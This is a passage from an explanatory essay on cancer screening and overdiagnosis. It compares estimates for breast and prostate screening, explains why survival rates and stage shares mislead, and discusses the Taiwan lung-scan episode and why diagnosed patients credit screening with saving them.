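The two sides disagree far more about how many women are overdiagnosed for each death prevented. Welch and Frankel cite estimates from two to ten, while Duffy and colleagues' figures imply about one for every two deaths prevented. Some of the gap comes from different methods of estimating overdiagnosis, but Duffy and colleagues also make two good criticisms of the highest estimate. It covers only ten years, so it includes the extra diagnoses that appear as soon as screening starts but misses many of the prevented deaths, which would have happened later. It also doesn't distinguish between women invited to screening and women who attended, which makes the benefit of attending look smaller.

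Duffy and colleagues' ratio depends on some favourable figures, though. The Swedish trial found a 38% cut in deaths in this age group, while the trials together suggest about 22% for women over 50, according to Keen and Keen. The English estimate of overdiagnosis is also sensitive to the projection for women over 70. The 5% error considered earlier would raise the estimate from 2.3 to almost 6 per 1,000, or about one overdiagnosed case for each death prevented.

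The lowest estimate that Welch and Frankel cite is two women overdiagnosed for each death prevented, roughly the reverse of Duffy and colleagues' ratio. The evidence doesn't settle whether breast screening saves more women than it overdiagnoses, but it fairly consistently suggests that screening saves only a minority of the women whose cancers it finds.

### Prostate cancer

Early estimates for prostate screening were much worse. In 2009, Gilbert Welch and the urologist Peter Albertsen compared the extra diagnoses since PSA testing began with the fall in deaths, using American data from 1986 to 2005. Durgin's *A million overdiagnosed* reports that they found about a million extra men had been diagnosed and treated. If screening accounted for the entire fall in deaths, more than 20 men had to be diagnosed for each death prevented. If better treatment accounted for some of the fall, which Welch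 and Albertsen thought more likely, the number was at least 50.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Welch and Albertsen had no unscreened control group, so they had to guess how much of the fall in deaths was due to screening. Their data also ended in 2005, too early to include the deaths that screening in the 1990s and 2000s prevented after that year.

The best evidence now comes from the European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC), the large trial of PSA testing mentioned earlier. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports results after a median of 23 years for 162,236 men who were 55 to 69 when they joined. Deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower in the group invited to screening (95% confidence interval 5% to 20%). According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, 1.4% of the invited men and 1.6% of the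 control group had died of the disease. Screening prevented one death from prostate cancer for every 456 men invited and every 12 men diagnosed.

The number diagnosed per death prevented has fallen with each report. Hugosson, Roobol and colleagues (2019), in *A 16-year Follow-up of the European Randomized study of Screening*, give 48 after nine years, 26 after 13 and 18 after 16. Deaths from prostate cancer often come decades after the tumour first becomes detectable, so the benefit took a long time to appear, while diagnoses in the control group were catching up. The median follow-up since the last screening test was only eight years, according to *Evaluating the impact of age on prostate cancer overdiagnosis*, so the number could fall further.

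In "one death averted for every 12 men diagnosed", the 12 are extra diagnoses, beyond those in the control group. The figure is easy to misread as a one in 12 chance that screening saved a man with a screen-detected cancer. Hugosson and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the number of men invited per death prevented (456) by the excess rate of diagnosis. *Screening reduces prostate cancer mortality, even after more than twenty years* (Scheerders, 2025) gives the excess as 27 per 1,000 men, and 456 × 27/1,000 is about 12.

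By the trial's latest follow-up, about 14% of the invited men had been diagnosed with prostate cancer, or 1,400 in every 10,000. Screening prevented 22 deaths per 10,000 invited men, so it saved roughly 1.6% of those diagnosed. Screening did not find all 1,400 cancers. Some surfaced between tests, after screening had stopped, or in men who never attended. Hugosson and colleagues report that screening found roughly 5,000 cancers, perhaps half of the total in the invited group. If so, screening saved about 3% of the men whose cancers it found, or about one in 30.

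This estimate is crude. The uncertainty in the number of deaths prevented could alone put it anywhere from about 1% to 5%. Some men in the control group also had PSA tests, which may have hidden some of the benefit. But one in 30 is much closer than one in 12 to the true chance that screening saved a screen-detected man's life.

Not all of the 12 extra men were overdiagnosed, since some of their cancers might still have caused symptoms later. Monique Roobol, who led the study, told Scheerders that at least half of the extra cancers would most likely never have caused symptoms. That implies between 6 and 12 overdiagnosed men for each death prevented. This ratio is much better than Welch and Albertsen's, but still worse than most estimates for breast screening.

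The oncologist Derek Raghavan doubts that even this benefit is worth having. In *'Prostate Screening Saved My Life'* (2026), he objects that no trial has shown that PSA screening reduces deaths from all causes. He argues that counting only prostate cancer deaths could hide harm from treatment.

The lack of a detectable effect on total deaths is weak evidence against screening, because ERSPC was too small to detect the effect we would expect. The trial prevented prostate cancer deaths in 0.22% of the invited men. If about half of the men in each group have died by now, as in the Dutch part of the trial, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.25 percentage points in total deaths. That variation could easily hide a real benefit of 0.22 points, but it could also hide a small number of deaths caused by treatment. Raghavan is therefore right that the trial has not shown that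 screened men live longer overall.

### What a survivor can truthfully say

Raghavan's article takes its title from a 2026 Super Bowl advertisement in which a patient said that PSA screening had saved his life. He may be right, but he cannot know. If screening detected his cancer, the European trial suggests that the chance it saved his life is about one in 30.

These probabilities are averages over everyone with a screen-detected cancer, and a particular patient may be able to estimate their own chance a little more precisely. Patients who are still alive are slightly more likely than average to have been saved, because the average includes people who died despite screening. If 10% of Welch and Frankel's 1,910 women had died of their cancers, the 250 women saved would be 15% of the survivors, compared with 13% of the whole group. The type of tumour matters too. A woman with low-grade DCIS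 is less likely to have been saved than a woman with a fast-growing invasive cancer that doctors caught just before it spread, though neither can be sure whether screening saved her.

Calling patients "saved" also implies that screening either prevents a death completely or does nothing. Keen and Keen point out that the trials can't show whether a few women were cured or many died of breast cancer somewhat later than they otherwise would have. If screening mostly delays deaths, more patients benefit than these estimates suggest, but each gains less.

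A woman whose breast cancer was found by screening at age 50 can truthfully say the mammogram may have saved her life. If screening cuts breast cancer deaths by a fifth, the probability that it did is at most about one in eight on Welch and Frankel's figures, and perhaps one in five on Duffy and colleagues' more favourable ones.

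## How extra diagnoses make a programme look successful

A patient can't tell whether screening saved her, and the people who run a screening programme can be misled too, even with figures for thousands of patients. When a test finds more harmless disease, three common figures improve even if just as many people die of cancer as before: the number of cancers found, the share found at an early stage, and the survival rate, which is the share of diagnosed people still alive after a set time, usually five or ten years.

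### The same 600 deaths

*Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) gives an example. Without screening, 1,000 people learn from their symptoms that they have a progressive cancer. Five years later 400 are alive, so the survival rate is 40%. Screening finds another 2,000 people whose cancers would never have progressed. All 2,000 are alive five years later, so 2,400 of the 3,000 patients have survived and the rate rises to 80%.

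The table adds one invented figure, that 300 of the 1,000 progressive cancers were at an early stage when doctors found them, and the assumption that all the harmless ones were also at an early stage.

| | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Found early | 300 (30%) | 2,300 (77%) |
| Alive after five years | 400 (40%) | 2,400 (80%) |
| Dead after five years | 600 | 600 |

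If *a* of *n* patients survive and a test adds *x* harmless cases, the survival rate goes from *a*/*n* to (*a* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). The rate gets closer to 100% as *x* grows, while the number of deaths stays at *n* − *a*.

Two harmless cancers for every dangerous one is an extreme case. If 15 of every 100 diagnosed cancers are harmless, how much they raise the survival rate depends on how deadly the others are. Counting them raises the rate only from 80% to 83% for a less deadly cancer, but from 20% to 32% for a deadlier one.

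Survival can also rise without any overdiagnosis, because of lead time. In another of Wegwarth and colleagues' examples, patients are diagnosed at 67 because of symptoms and all die at 70, so their five-year survival is 0%. If screening finds the disease at 60 and they still die at 70, five-year survival is 100%, even though nobody lives longer.

Survival after a heart attack is easier to interpret. Lumley (2014), in *Survival of the fittest*, argues that a heart attack happens at a definite moment, so five-year survival can improve only if people live longer. That is slightly too strong, because more sensitive blood tests now detect milder heart attacks, which can also raise the figure, but no test can diagnose a heart attack seven years earlier.

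England's health service has a target of diagnosing 75% of cancers at stage 1 or 2 by 2028, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Cancer survival rates*. Coleman, Matz and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends over 48 years in a one-number index of survival* that the share has stayed at around 54% to 56% since 2013. If 55 of every 100 cancers are found early now, also diagnosing 80 harmless early-stage cancers would raise the share to 75% (135 of 180) without changing the number of people with advanced cancer.

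A better measure is the number of advanced cancers per head of population. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* explains that overdiagnosis has almost no effect on this number in otherwise healthy people, because overdiagnosed cancers are very rarely advanced. But it lowers the proportion of cancers that are advanced, because it increases the total number diagnosed. The NHS cancer plan also aims to reduce the rate of diagnosis at stages 3 and 4. If that means the rate per head, finding harmless disease can't help to meet this aim.

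### Why deaths in a randomised trial are a fairer test

Disease-specific mortality is the number of people who die of the disease divided by the number of people in the population, diagnosed or not. In a trial, the population is everyone randomly assigned to a group. If the 600 deaths in the example occurred among 100,000 people, mortality is 6 per 1,000 with or without the 2,000 extra diagnoses. The overdiagnosed people were already counted in the 100,000, and by definition they don't die of the disease.

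Lead time makes no difference either, because researchers start counting when people enter the trial, not when they are diagnosed. A man who dies at 70 adds one death to his group whether he learned of his cancer at 60 or at 67.

National death rates also have these two advantages, but they change for reasons unrelated to screening, such as a fall in smoking or a new drug. In a trial, such changes should affect both groups about equally. Trials can still go wrong if doctors record the wrong cause of death. Deaths from the disease also don't include every death that treatment causes, which was Raghavan's objection to the evidence on PSA screening.

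### Black and Welch's cycle

In 1993, well before their 2010 paper on overdiagnosis, Black and Welch argued that better imaging misleads doctors about how common a disease is and how well treatment works. Black extended the argument in 1998. The cycle runs like this:

1. A more sensitive scan detects smaller and milder abnormalities.
2. More people get the diagnosis, so the disease looks more common.
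3. The new patients have milder disease, so average results after treatment improve and the treatment looks more effective.
4. A common disease with an effective treatment seems worth looking for, so doctors test more people and treat milder cases, which leads to more such diagnoses.

Doctors who look honestly at their own results can keep this cycle going.

Something very similar seems to have happened in Taiwan, where hospitals began promoting CT scans for lung cancer in the mid-2000s. Much of the advertising featured young women, although fewer than 5% of Taiwanese women smoke. In *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2022) used the national cancer registry to examine what followed.

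| Lung cancer in Taiwanese women | 2004 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage diagnoses per 100,000 | 2.3 | 14.4 (2018) |
| Late-stage diagnoses per 100,000 | 18.7 | 19.3 (2018) |
| Share found early | 11% | 43% (2018) |
| Five-year survival | 18% | 40% (2013) |
| Deaths per 100,000 | 17 | 16 (2018) |

The first, third and fourth rows make the programme look very successful. Survival rose from average for a rich country to arguably the highest in the world. But late-stage diagnoses didn't fall, as they should have if the scans had been catching dangerous cancers early. Gao and colleagues estimate that 7,000 to 12,000 women were overdiagnosed.

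The extra cases can account for most of the rise in survival. Total diagnoses per head rose by 28% between 2004 and 2013. If 18 of every 100 patients survived at first and the 28 extra patients all had harmless cancers, survival would rise to 46 out of 128, or 36%. That is 18 of the 22 percentage points, so better treatment and any other causes would account for only four.

The registry doesn't record who had a scan, which is a real weakness of the study. Lung cancer might also have become more common, but women's exposure to tobacco smoke was falling, and a real increase is unlikely to have been confined to early stages. Late-stage diagnoses might still fall eventually, but that would require lead times of a decade or more, and the usual estimate for CT is about two years. Gao and colleagues accept that the scans may have prevented a few deaths.

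Lung operations on women rose along with the diagnoses, from about 800 a year in 2000 to about 8,000 in 2018. The extra diagnoses also distorted views of who is at risk. More than 90% of Taiwanese women with lung cancer have never smoked, which makes smoking look less important and seems to justify scanning even more non-smokers.

### What doctors take as proof

Wegwarth and colleagues tested whether doctors can tell these statistics apart. In an online survey in 2010 and 2011, 412 primary care physicians in the United States each read about two imaginary screening tests, one described by its effect on survival and the other by its effect on deaths. The researchers took both sets of figures from prostate cancer without telling the doctors, who were in effect judging the same kind of test twice.

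| | Test described by survival | Test described by deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Effect shown to the doctors | Five-year survival rises from 68% to 99% | Deaths fall from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 |
| Would definitely recommend it | 69% | 23% |
| Would definitely or probably recommend it | 95% | 70% |
| Said that it saves lives | About 80% | 60% |
| Of those, called the benefit large or very large | 83% | 28% |

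Some of this difference may reflect the size of the numbers. A rise of 31 percentage points looks impressive, while a doctor could reasonably be lukewarm about a fall of 0.4 deaths per 1,000. But many doctors misread the survival figures. Of those who thought the first test saved lives, nearly half said it would prevent 300 to 310 deaths per 1,000 people screened, apparently because they had subtracted 68% from 99%.

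When asked directly what proves that a screening test saves lives, 81% of the doctors correctly chose lower mortality in a randomised trial. But 76% also accepted better five-year survival as proof, and 47% accepted the detection of more cancers, though neither by itself proves that a test saves lives.

Extra diagnoses even made the second test more attractive to doctors. The researchers gave them the figures on deaths, then added that screening raised the number of cancers diagnosed from 27 to 46 per 1,000 people. That is 19 extra diagnoses for 0.4 fewer deaths, or about 47 for each death prevented, which should have made doctors more cautious. But 62% said they were now more likely to recommend the test, and only 6% said they were less likely to.

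A short explanation didn't reliably help. After a note saying that better survival doesn't prove a benefit, 29% of the doctors became more likely to recommend the first test and 21% became less likely. A note about overdiagnosis worked better on the second test. After it, 40% of the doctors became less likely to recommend the test, but 23% became more likely.

The survey measured doctors' answers about hypothetical tests, not what they do with patients, and it left out the harms of screening. It is also 15 years old, so doctors today may do better. An earlier pilot study with a small convenience sample of German physicians had similar results.

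Specialists and charities still present survival as evidence of success. *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* describes the launch of an international handbook on preventing oral cancer, where a panelist cited better five-year survival through early detection as a success story. In January 2026, the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* led with the news that five-year survival for all cancers combined had reached 70% for the first time.

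Otis Brawley, the society's former chief medical officer, objected in The Cancer Letter's *With five-year cancer survival at an all-time high* that the press release mentioned the rise in liver cancer survival from 7% to 22% but not the 50% rise in liver cancer deaths over the same period. Treatment may still have improved, since deaths can rise because more people get the disease.

According to the same article, the society says that changes in mortality are the better measure of progress, but that the public finds a seven in ten chance of surviving more meaningful. That is probably true. But the seven include people whose cancers were never going to kill them, so the figure is too hopeful for someone whose cancer has already caused symptoms.

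### Melanoma and lung cancer

Welch used two cancers to show how far survival and deaths can diverge in a lecture to the American Urological Association in May 2026. According to AUA Daily News' *The hidden cost of looking harder for cancer* (2026), ten-year survival for melanoma rose from 50% to nearly 100% between 1971 and 2018, while the death rate didn't change. For lung cancer, survival improved only slightly, but the death rate halved. (The article also describes the survival rate upside down, as diagnoses divided by survivors.)

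The article doesn't name a country, and its figures don't all fit a single one. The survival figures look British. Coleman and colleagues, covering the same years in England and Wales, found that ten-year melanoma survival was above 90% by 2018 and that lung cancer survival had improved very little. Medical Xpress (2014) gives 46% as the melanoma figure four decades earlier.

British death rates don't match the lecture, though. Cancer Research UK's *Melanoma skin cancer mortality statistics* show that the UK melanoma death rate rose by 141% between the early 1970s and 2017–2019, and was stable only in the last decade of that period. Cancer Research UK's *Lung cancer statistics* show that lung cancer deaths have fallen by 39% since the early 1970s, falling by 65% in men but rising by 65% in women.

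The claim that melanoma deaths were unchanged fits the United States better. Welch, Kramer and Black (2019), in *Epidemiologic Signatures in Cancer*, found that the death rate there was stable from 1975 to 2015 while diagnoses rose. The lecture may have combined British survival figures with American death rates, or the article may have misreported the lecture.

The British figures show a sharper contrast. Melanoma survival roughly doubled while the death rate more than doubled, and lung cancer deaths fell by well over a third while survival hardly improved. But the figures are a worse example of pure overdiagnosis. More people are dying of melanoma, so dangerous melanoma has probably become more common too, and survival rose because diagnoses increased even faster than deaths.

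Lung cancer deaths fell mainly because fewer people got the disease. Welch and colleagues found that diagnoses and deaths in the American data rose and fell together, about three decades after smoking did. Prevention lowers the death rate but does not raise the survival rate, which is measured only among people who have cancer.

Stomach cancer is an even clearer case. Among white Americans, deaths from it fell by 90% between 1950 and 2018, according to SEER, the US government's cancer statistics programme, but five-year survival rose only from 12% to 28%. Melanoma deaths in the same population increased by 115%, yet five-year survival rose from 49% to 93%, which would make melanoma look like the great success of the period if survival were the measure.

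*On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates* recounts a study from 2000 in which Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin compared many cancers. They found no correlation between gains in survival and falls in deaths. Survival had improved most for the cancers whose diagnoses had increased most, as one would expect if much of the gain came from finding more cancer.

### When better survival is real

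Survival is a good measure in a trial of a treatment. All the patients already have a diagnosis, and researchers assign the new drug at random and measure survival from the same starting point in both groups. If more patients in one group are alive after five years, the drug has probably helped them. Wegwarth and colleagues suspect that many doctors apply the same reasoning to screening, where it doesn't hold.

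In national statistics, a rise in survival is convincing when diagnoses are stable and deaths fall. Hodgkin's lymphoma fits this pattern in Welch and colleagues' data, where deaths fell slowly over 40 years as treatment improved. Deaths from chronic myeloid leukaemia dropped steeply around 2000, when the drug imatinib arrived. Finding more harmless disease can't explain either decline.

Better survival among patients with advanced cancer is also a good sign, because overdiagnosis adds mostly early cases. The *Annual Report to the Nation on the Status of Cancer, Part 1* shows that two-year survival for Americans with melanoma that had spread to distant organs was flat for those diagnosed from 2001 to 2009, then rose by about 3% a year until 2014. More sensitive scans could have produced some of that rise by detecting tiny metastases and moving healthier patients into the advanced group. But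 *Epidemiology of Melanoma* reports that mortality also fell, by 18% among white Americans between 2013 and 2016, after the approval of new drugs. So there has been real progress against melanoma, even though it is the standard example of misleading survival figures.

Coleman and colleagues go further and argue that survival, not mortality, is the key measure of how well a health system deals with cancer. They think cancer mortality is becoming less informative because, as treatment improves, more people with cancer die of something else and their death certificates don't give cancer as the underlying cause. This is a weak objection to using mortality to judge screening, because a patient who recovers from cancer and dies of a stroke at 85 is a success that a lower cancer death rate should reflect.

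Coleman and colleagues have a stronger case about treatment. Mortality depends on both how many people get cancer and how well doctors treat them, and survival can separate the two if doctors keep diagnosing the same kinds of cancer. That probably wasn't so for two cancers in their own results. Prostate cancer survival rose faster between the early 1990s and 2010, which they attribute partly to PSA tests finding less aggressive tumours. Bladder cancer survival fell, from 53% to 46% in men between 2000–2001 and 2018. Treatment had probably not got worse, but pathologists had stopped classifying some tumours with a very good prognosis as invasive cancer, which removed the patients most likely to survive from the statistics.

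## Why diagnosed people feel saved

Survival figures can mislead doctors, but most patients never look at them. Patients judge a test by what happened to them afterwards, and almost any outcome after cancer screening can make the test seem worthwhile.

### What people conclude from each result

Ransohoff, Collins and Fowler (2002) argue in *Why is prostate cancer screening so common* that American doctors and patients were enthusiastic about the PSA test before anyone knew whether it saved lives because prostate screening is "a system without negative feedback". They consider a man deciding whether to have the test and then whether to have treatment, and ask how he and his doctor would later feel about each decision.

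A man whose screening test is normal is grateful for the reassurance, and a man diagnosed with cancer is grateful that his doctor found it early. Both thank the doctor for recommending the test, which gives the doctor an incentive to recommend it to the next patient.

Even treatment that harms patients may not give them second thoughts. After surgery to remove the prostate, about 60% of men at the time could not have an erection and 30% needed pads for leaking urine, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Researchers find little evidence to explain the enthusiasm for aggressive screening*, a US government summary of the research. But a man with both problems may believe that the operation also cured a cancer that would have killed him, and so accept them as necessary for staying alive.

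The table adds two more outcomes, a false alarm and a cancer that comes back.

| What happens | What the patient may well conclude | What the patient cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Normal result | "I'm healthy, and now I know" | Whether a harmful cancer was missed, until it causes symptoms |
| False alarm | "It was frightening, but better safe than sorry" | Whether the next test will be worth the fright |
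| Cancer treated, patient well | "They caught it in time" | Whether the cancer would ever have caused harm |
| Cancer treated, patient alive but impotent | "I lost something, but I'm alive" | Whether he would be alive and unharmed without the test |
| Cancer returns after treatment | "We should have found it sooner or treated it harder" | Whether either would have helped |

The last row is bad news, but it rarely counts against screening. *Undergoing radical treatment for prostate cancer and its impact on wellbeing* reports interviews with treated men, some of whom had a recurrence after radiotherapy. These men believed that removing the whole prostate would have prevented it. They may have been right, but they regretted having had too little treatment. Similarly, someone who develops advanced cancer after a normal result has reason to want a more sensitive test or more frequent tests. Much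 of the negative feedback is therefore an argument for more screening.

There are exceptions. A man who gets a serious infection from a biopsy that finds no cancer can reasonably blame the PSA test that led to it. Ransohoff and colleagues allow for such cases with the phrase "almost no" negative feedback. But a man who has an unnecessary operation and recovers can't blame the test in the same way, because he has no way of knowing that the operation was unnecessary.

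The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality also describes a comparison between the Seattle area and Connecticut that shows how little anyone could have learned from patients alone. In the late 1980s, men aged 65 to 79 in the Seattle area had PSA tests at more than five times the rate in Connecticut. Over about ten years, surgeons removed the prostates of 27 per 1,000 of the Seattle men and 5 per 1,000 of the Connecticut men. Yet by 1997 the two groups had died of prostate cancer at similar rates.

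Seattle therefore had about 22 more men per 1,000 who had undergone surgery and could believe that it had saved them. Eleven years was too short to rule out a later benefit, since the full effect of PSA testing took much longer to appear in the European trial. But a Seattle urologist in 1997 would have seen many thankful survivors whether or not a benefit would appear later.

Ransohoff and colleagues reason about how patients and doctors would react, but they don't estimate how many patients are grateful. They say their argument doesn't depend on screening being useless. The same reactions would encourage doctors and patients if screening worked, so they are poor evidence of whether it does.

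### How glad people are to have been tested

False alarms are the best place to look for discontent, because they are the one common harm of screening that patients can recognise. In an American survey that Schwartz and colleagues published in 2004, 98% of people who had had a false positive were glad they had been tested. They knew the alarm had been wrong, so they can't have thought the test had cured them. People can therefore be glad of a test without feeling saved by it, and gratitude for screening doesn't come only from overdiagnosis.

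Men who have had prostate cancer also strongly favour testing. In May 2012, the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on preventive medicine, recommended against PSA screening. *Prostate cancer survivors' beliefs about screening and treatment decision-making experiences* (2015) reports a later survey of men with localised prostate cancer. Of these, 86.5% still strongly supported yearly PSA tests for men of 50 and over, and only 19.1% knew what the task force had recommended.

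Men who had come across the recommendation and the debate about overtreatment were less enthusiastic about screening and treatment, but they had no more regret about being tested. The debate may have made them less enthusiastic, or less enthusiastic men may have paid more attention to it. The survey also included only patients, so it can't show whether they would have been as supportive without a diagnosis.

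Interviews show more clearly what patients are thankful for. *Men's experiences of receiving a prostate cancer diagnosis after opportunistic screening* (Gellerstedt, Langius‐Eklöf and colleagues, 2022) analysed interviews with 17 Swedish men who had recently had treatment intended to cure them. The men described the test as a lifesaver. Several thought it unjust that Sweden had a national mammography programme for women and nothing similar for men, and they were eager for other men to be tested. If treatment ended their sex lives, they considered that a small sacrifice for survival.

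Some of these men knew about overdiagnosis but thought finding cancer in time mattered more. Twelve of the 17 had finished treatment less than six months earlier, and it would be years before they could know whether it had worked, let alone whether they had needed it. Their gratitude must have come from the diagnosis and treatment themselves rather than from the outcome.

Even men whose prostate cancer goes untreated tend to be glad they know about it. *Psychosocial consequences of potential overdiagnosis in prostate cancer* (Nielsen, Spalletta and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 12 Danish men who had regular check-ups instead of treatment for low-risk tumours. About 90% of such tumours are thought to be overdiagnosed. The men understood that they would probably die with the cancer, not from it, and most had asked for the PSA test themselves.

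The diagnosis had still upset many of them. One man couldn't sleep, another regularly checked his lymph nodes for signs of spread, and a third thought of his cancer whenever he urinated. But they generally felt it was good to know, and none considered giving up the check-ups. Two of them had lived with the diagnosis for ten years or more without treatment. A living patient can hardly have much stronger evidence that his tumour is harmless, but he can also take those years as a sign that the check-ups are keeping him safe.

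The two studies included only 29 interviewees, all of whom had agreed to talk to researchers about their cancer. Their accounts show what gratitude after a diagnosis can be like, but not how common it is.

### Regret about treatment

Surveys of regret are much larger, and most find that only a small minority of treated men wish they had chosen differently. In *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors*, Lunger, Meissner and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,408 German men an average of 16.5 years after surgery, and 10.9% said they would not make the same choice again. In *Association of Patient Comorbidities With Treatment Regret*, 11.0% of 981 men had regrets one year after treatment. *Approximately 12% of men regret prostate cancer treatment decisions (HCaP-NC)* (EE+ POEM Archive, 2026) reports a similar share.

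Results vary more in other studies. *Decision regret after prostate biopsy for prostate cancer diagnosis* cites one in which 4% of men regretted surgery, another in which 31% did, and an American study of 2,072 men, of whom 279 (13%) had regrets after five years. Around one in eight is a fair summary, but the figure depends on the patients and on how researchers word the question.

Regret is much rarer than harm. A year after treatment, 38.6% of the 981 men had worse sexual function than before it, and 37.3% had worse incontinence. At least seven in ten of the men with worse sexual function had no regrets, even assuming that every man with regrets was in that group. This fits Ransohoff and colleagues' prediction that patients discount even serious harms.

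There are two reasons not to read these figures as approval of screening. First, they leave out some of the people most likely to be unhappy. Men who have died can't answer a survey, and the German men who didn't reply had a lower quality of life than those who did.

A more basic problem is that the surveys asked about treatment, not screening. A man may regret choosing surgery over radiotherapy, or regret how he made that choice, and still be thankful for the test that found his cancer. Hilger, Schostak and colleagues (2021), in *Time pressure predicts decisional regret in men with localized prostate cancer*, found that men who felt rushed were more likely to have regrets later. In the German survey, regret was most common among men who had left the decision to their doctor (15.2%) and least common among those who had shared it (9.7%). Neither result shows whether the men should have been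 screened.

One German result does bear on overdiagnosis. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, men whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate were more likely to regret surgery than men whose cancer had (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 1.02 to 1.91). Lunger and colleagues suggest that some of these men later learned that monitoring might have been an option. The effect is small, and before the adjustment the rates of regret were 11.5% and 9.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that regret depends on more than how well the cancer turned out, since the men with contained tumours would otherwise be expected to regret surgery less.

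### What it costs to believe you were overdiagnosed

A few patients do come to suspect that they were overdiagnosed. In 2019 and 2020, a researcher interviewed 12 such women in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Nine had been diagnosed with DCIS and three with invasive breast cancer. Ten learned about overdiagnosis only after their own diagnosis, including two who had already been treated.

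Some were relieved by the discovery. They had felt healthy and doubted that they needed major surgery, and now they had a respectable reason for their doubts. Others were shocked, and several were very angry that nobody had told them before the mammogram. One woman had believed for about three years that screening had saved her life, because her cancer was invasive. Learning that some invasive cancers never progress either was one of the most painful experiences of her life.

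The suspicion also damaged their relationships. Women who questioned surgery described doctors who treated them as foolish or even suicidal, and one woman's husband told her that doctors knew best. They often found other patients in online breast cancer forums and support groups just as hostile. Some stopped going because they no longer thought of themselves as cancer patients, even though they had a cancer patient's scars, pain or higher travel insurance costs.

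Jeffers, Pilnick and Armstrong (2025), in *Disclosing the Decision to Decline Breast Screening and/or Breast Cancer Treatment*, also point to evidence that people may disapprove of someone who declines cancer screening. This gives anyone with doubts a reason to keep quiet, so other patients will hear fewer doubts.

None of the 12 women could find out whether she was right, and those who had refused surgery had to live with the possibility that they had needed it. One woman who was well after five years saw from her own case how overdiagnosis inflates survival rates. She pointed out that the statistics would count her as a success, though she might have been just as well if doctors had left her alone.

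A patient who believes screening saved her has an explanation for what she went through, and her doctors, family and fellow patients will usually agree. If she comes to believe she was overdiagnosed, she loses that explanation and is left with a grievance she can never prove. Many patients who hear about overdiagnosis may understandably decide that it must apply to someone else.

The interviews can't show how many do. Half the women came through blogs that discuss overdiagnosis, most of the others had contacted one of the researchers about her work on it, and 11 of the 12 had university degrees. Women who had heard of overdiagnosis but didn't care about it would not have volunteered. Not all 12 were against screening. One thought a mammogram had saved her life and was mainly pleased to have avoided excessive treatment.

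### Psychological explanations

The simplest explanation for feeling saved is that people infer a cause from a sequence of events. A woman has a mammogram, then surgery, and ten years later she is well, so she concludes that the screening and surgery kept her well. This is a reasonable inference. People correctly learn in the same way that antibiotics cured an infection or that a plumber fixed a leak, and the inference is also correct for perhaps one in eight women with a screen-detected breast cancer. For most of the others it is wrong, because they would have been well anyway or could have been treated successfully later.

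The interviews fit this explanation, since the Swedish men called the test a lifesaver, but they would probably have done so for other reasons too. A proper study of the explanation would tell some patients the probability that screening saved them and see whether they became less certain that it had than patients who weren't told. None of the patient studies described here did that.

A second explanation is that people want to justify a hard choice. According to the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when what they know conflicts with what they have done, and they often change their beliefs to remove the conflict. Someone who chose an operation that ended his sex life has a strong motive to believe that the operation was necessary.

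Nielsen and colleagues use this theory to interpret their interviews with the Danish men. In their view, some of the men exaggerated the danger of not knowing because they couldn't undo the decision to be tested. One compared prostate cancer to a bomb that suddenly leaves you critically ill, although his own tumour would probably never progress. This interpretation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. The man who made the comparison might have been afraid of cancer before he ever had a PSA test.

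*Evidence-based patient choice* comes slightly closer to a test, because it compared men treated for prostate cancer with men of the same age who had never had it. Both groups discussed a booklet on the treatment options. The treated men seemed to find this harder, and some thought the booklet was biased towards watchful waiting, which means leaving the cancer alone unless it causes trouble. One said he should have been told more about the psychological effects of surgery but would have made the same decision. Dissonance theory predicts these reactions, but the treated men also knew more about the subject, and their complaint about the booklet may have been fair.

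The regret surveys found the opposite. Men whose bowel problems got worse after treatment had about twice the odds of regret, and in the German survey men with a low quality of life also regretted surgery more often. If people justified their choices in proportion to what they had given up, these men should have been the most convinced that treatment was right. Self-justification may still explain why so many men with side effects have no regrets, but it evidently isn't strong enough to cancel out the effect of a bad result.

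People who have no treatment to justify can be defensive too. In *Preconceptions influence women's perceptions of information on breast cancer screening*, women struggled with the idea that screening leads to surgery for cancers that would never progress, and often objected or asked to hear the question again. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes similar reactions among women of screening age, including mistrust of the researchers' motives. If this is dissonance, the information conflicts with a belief in early detection that the women already held without a diagnosis, though a diagnosis may strengthen it.

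The third explanation does not depend on motive. *Decision regret in men living with and beyond nonmetastatic prostate cancer* points out that people feel regret only if they can imagine something other than what happened. A patient who has never heard of harmless cancer can imagine only one alternative to treatment, dying of the disease, and almost any outcome is better than that.

This explanation has somewhat better support. The women who suspected overdiagnosis generally had to learn that harmless cancers exist before they could think theirs might be one. The woman who had felt saved for three years changed her mind when she learned that invasive cancers can be harmless too. The extra regret among German men with contained tumours would also make sense if they had found out about monitoring.

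But knowing about an alternative is clearly not enough to change how people feel. The American patients who had heard of the debate about overtreatment regretted their PSA tests no more than the others, and the Danish men knew that their tumours were probably harmless. Perhaps people have to apply the idea to themselves, and most don't. Nobody has shown which of the three explanations matters most in screened patients, and all three could easily apply to the same person.

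### Whether a diagnosis makes people keener on screening

The popularity paradox requires diagnosed people to be grateful. It also requires that the diagnosis make them favour screening more, or that they influence people who haven't been diagnosed. But enthusiasm for screening is already very high among people who have never had cancer.

In the 2024 UK survey *Evolving attitudes towards cancer screening*, 93% of the 603 respondents thought screening was almost always a good idea. Only 36 respondents had ever had cancer. Even if all 36 agreed, so did at least 525 of the other 567, which is also 93%. Having a relative or close friend with cancer made no significant difference to the answers.

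The survey also asked about experience of screening. These percentages leave out people who answered "don't know".

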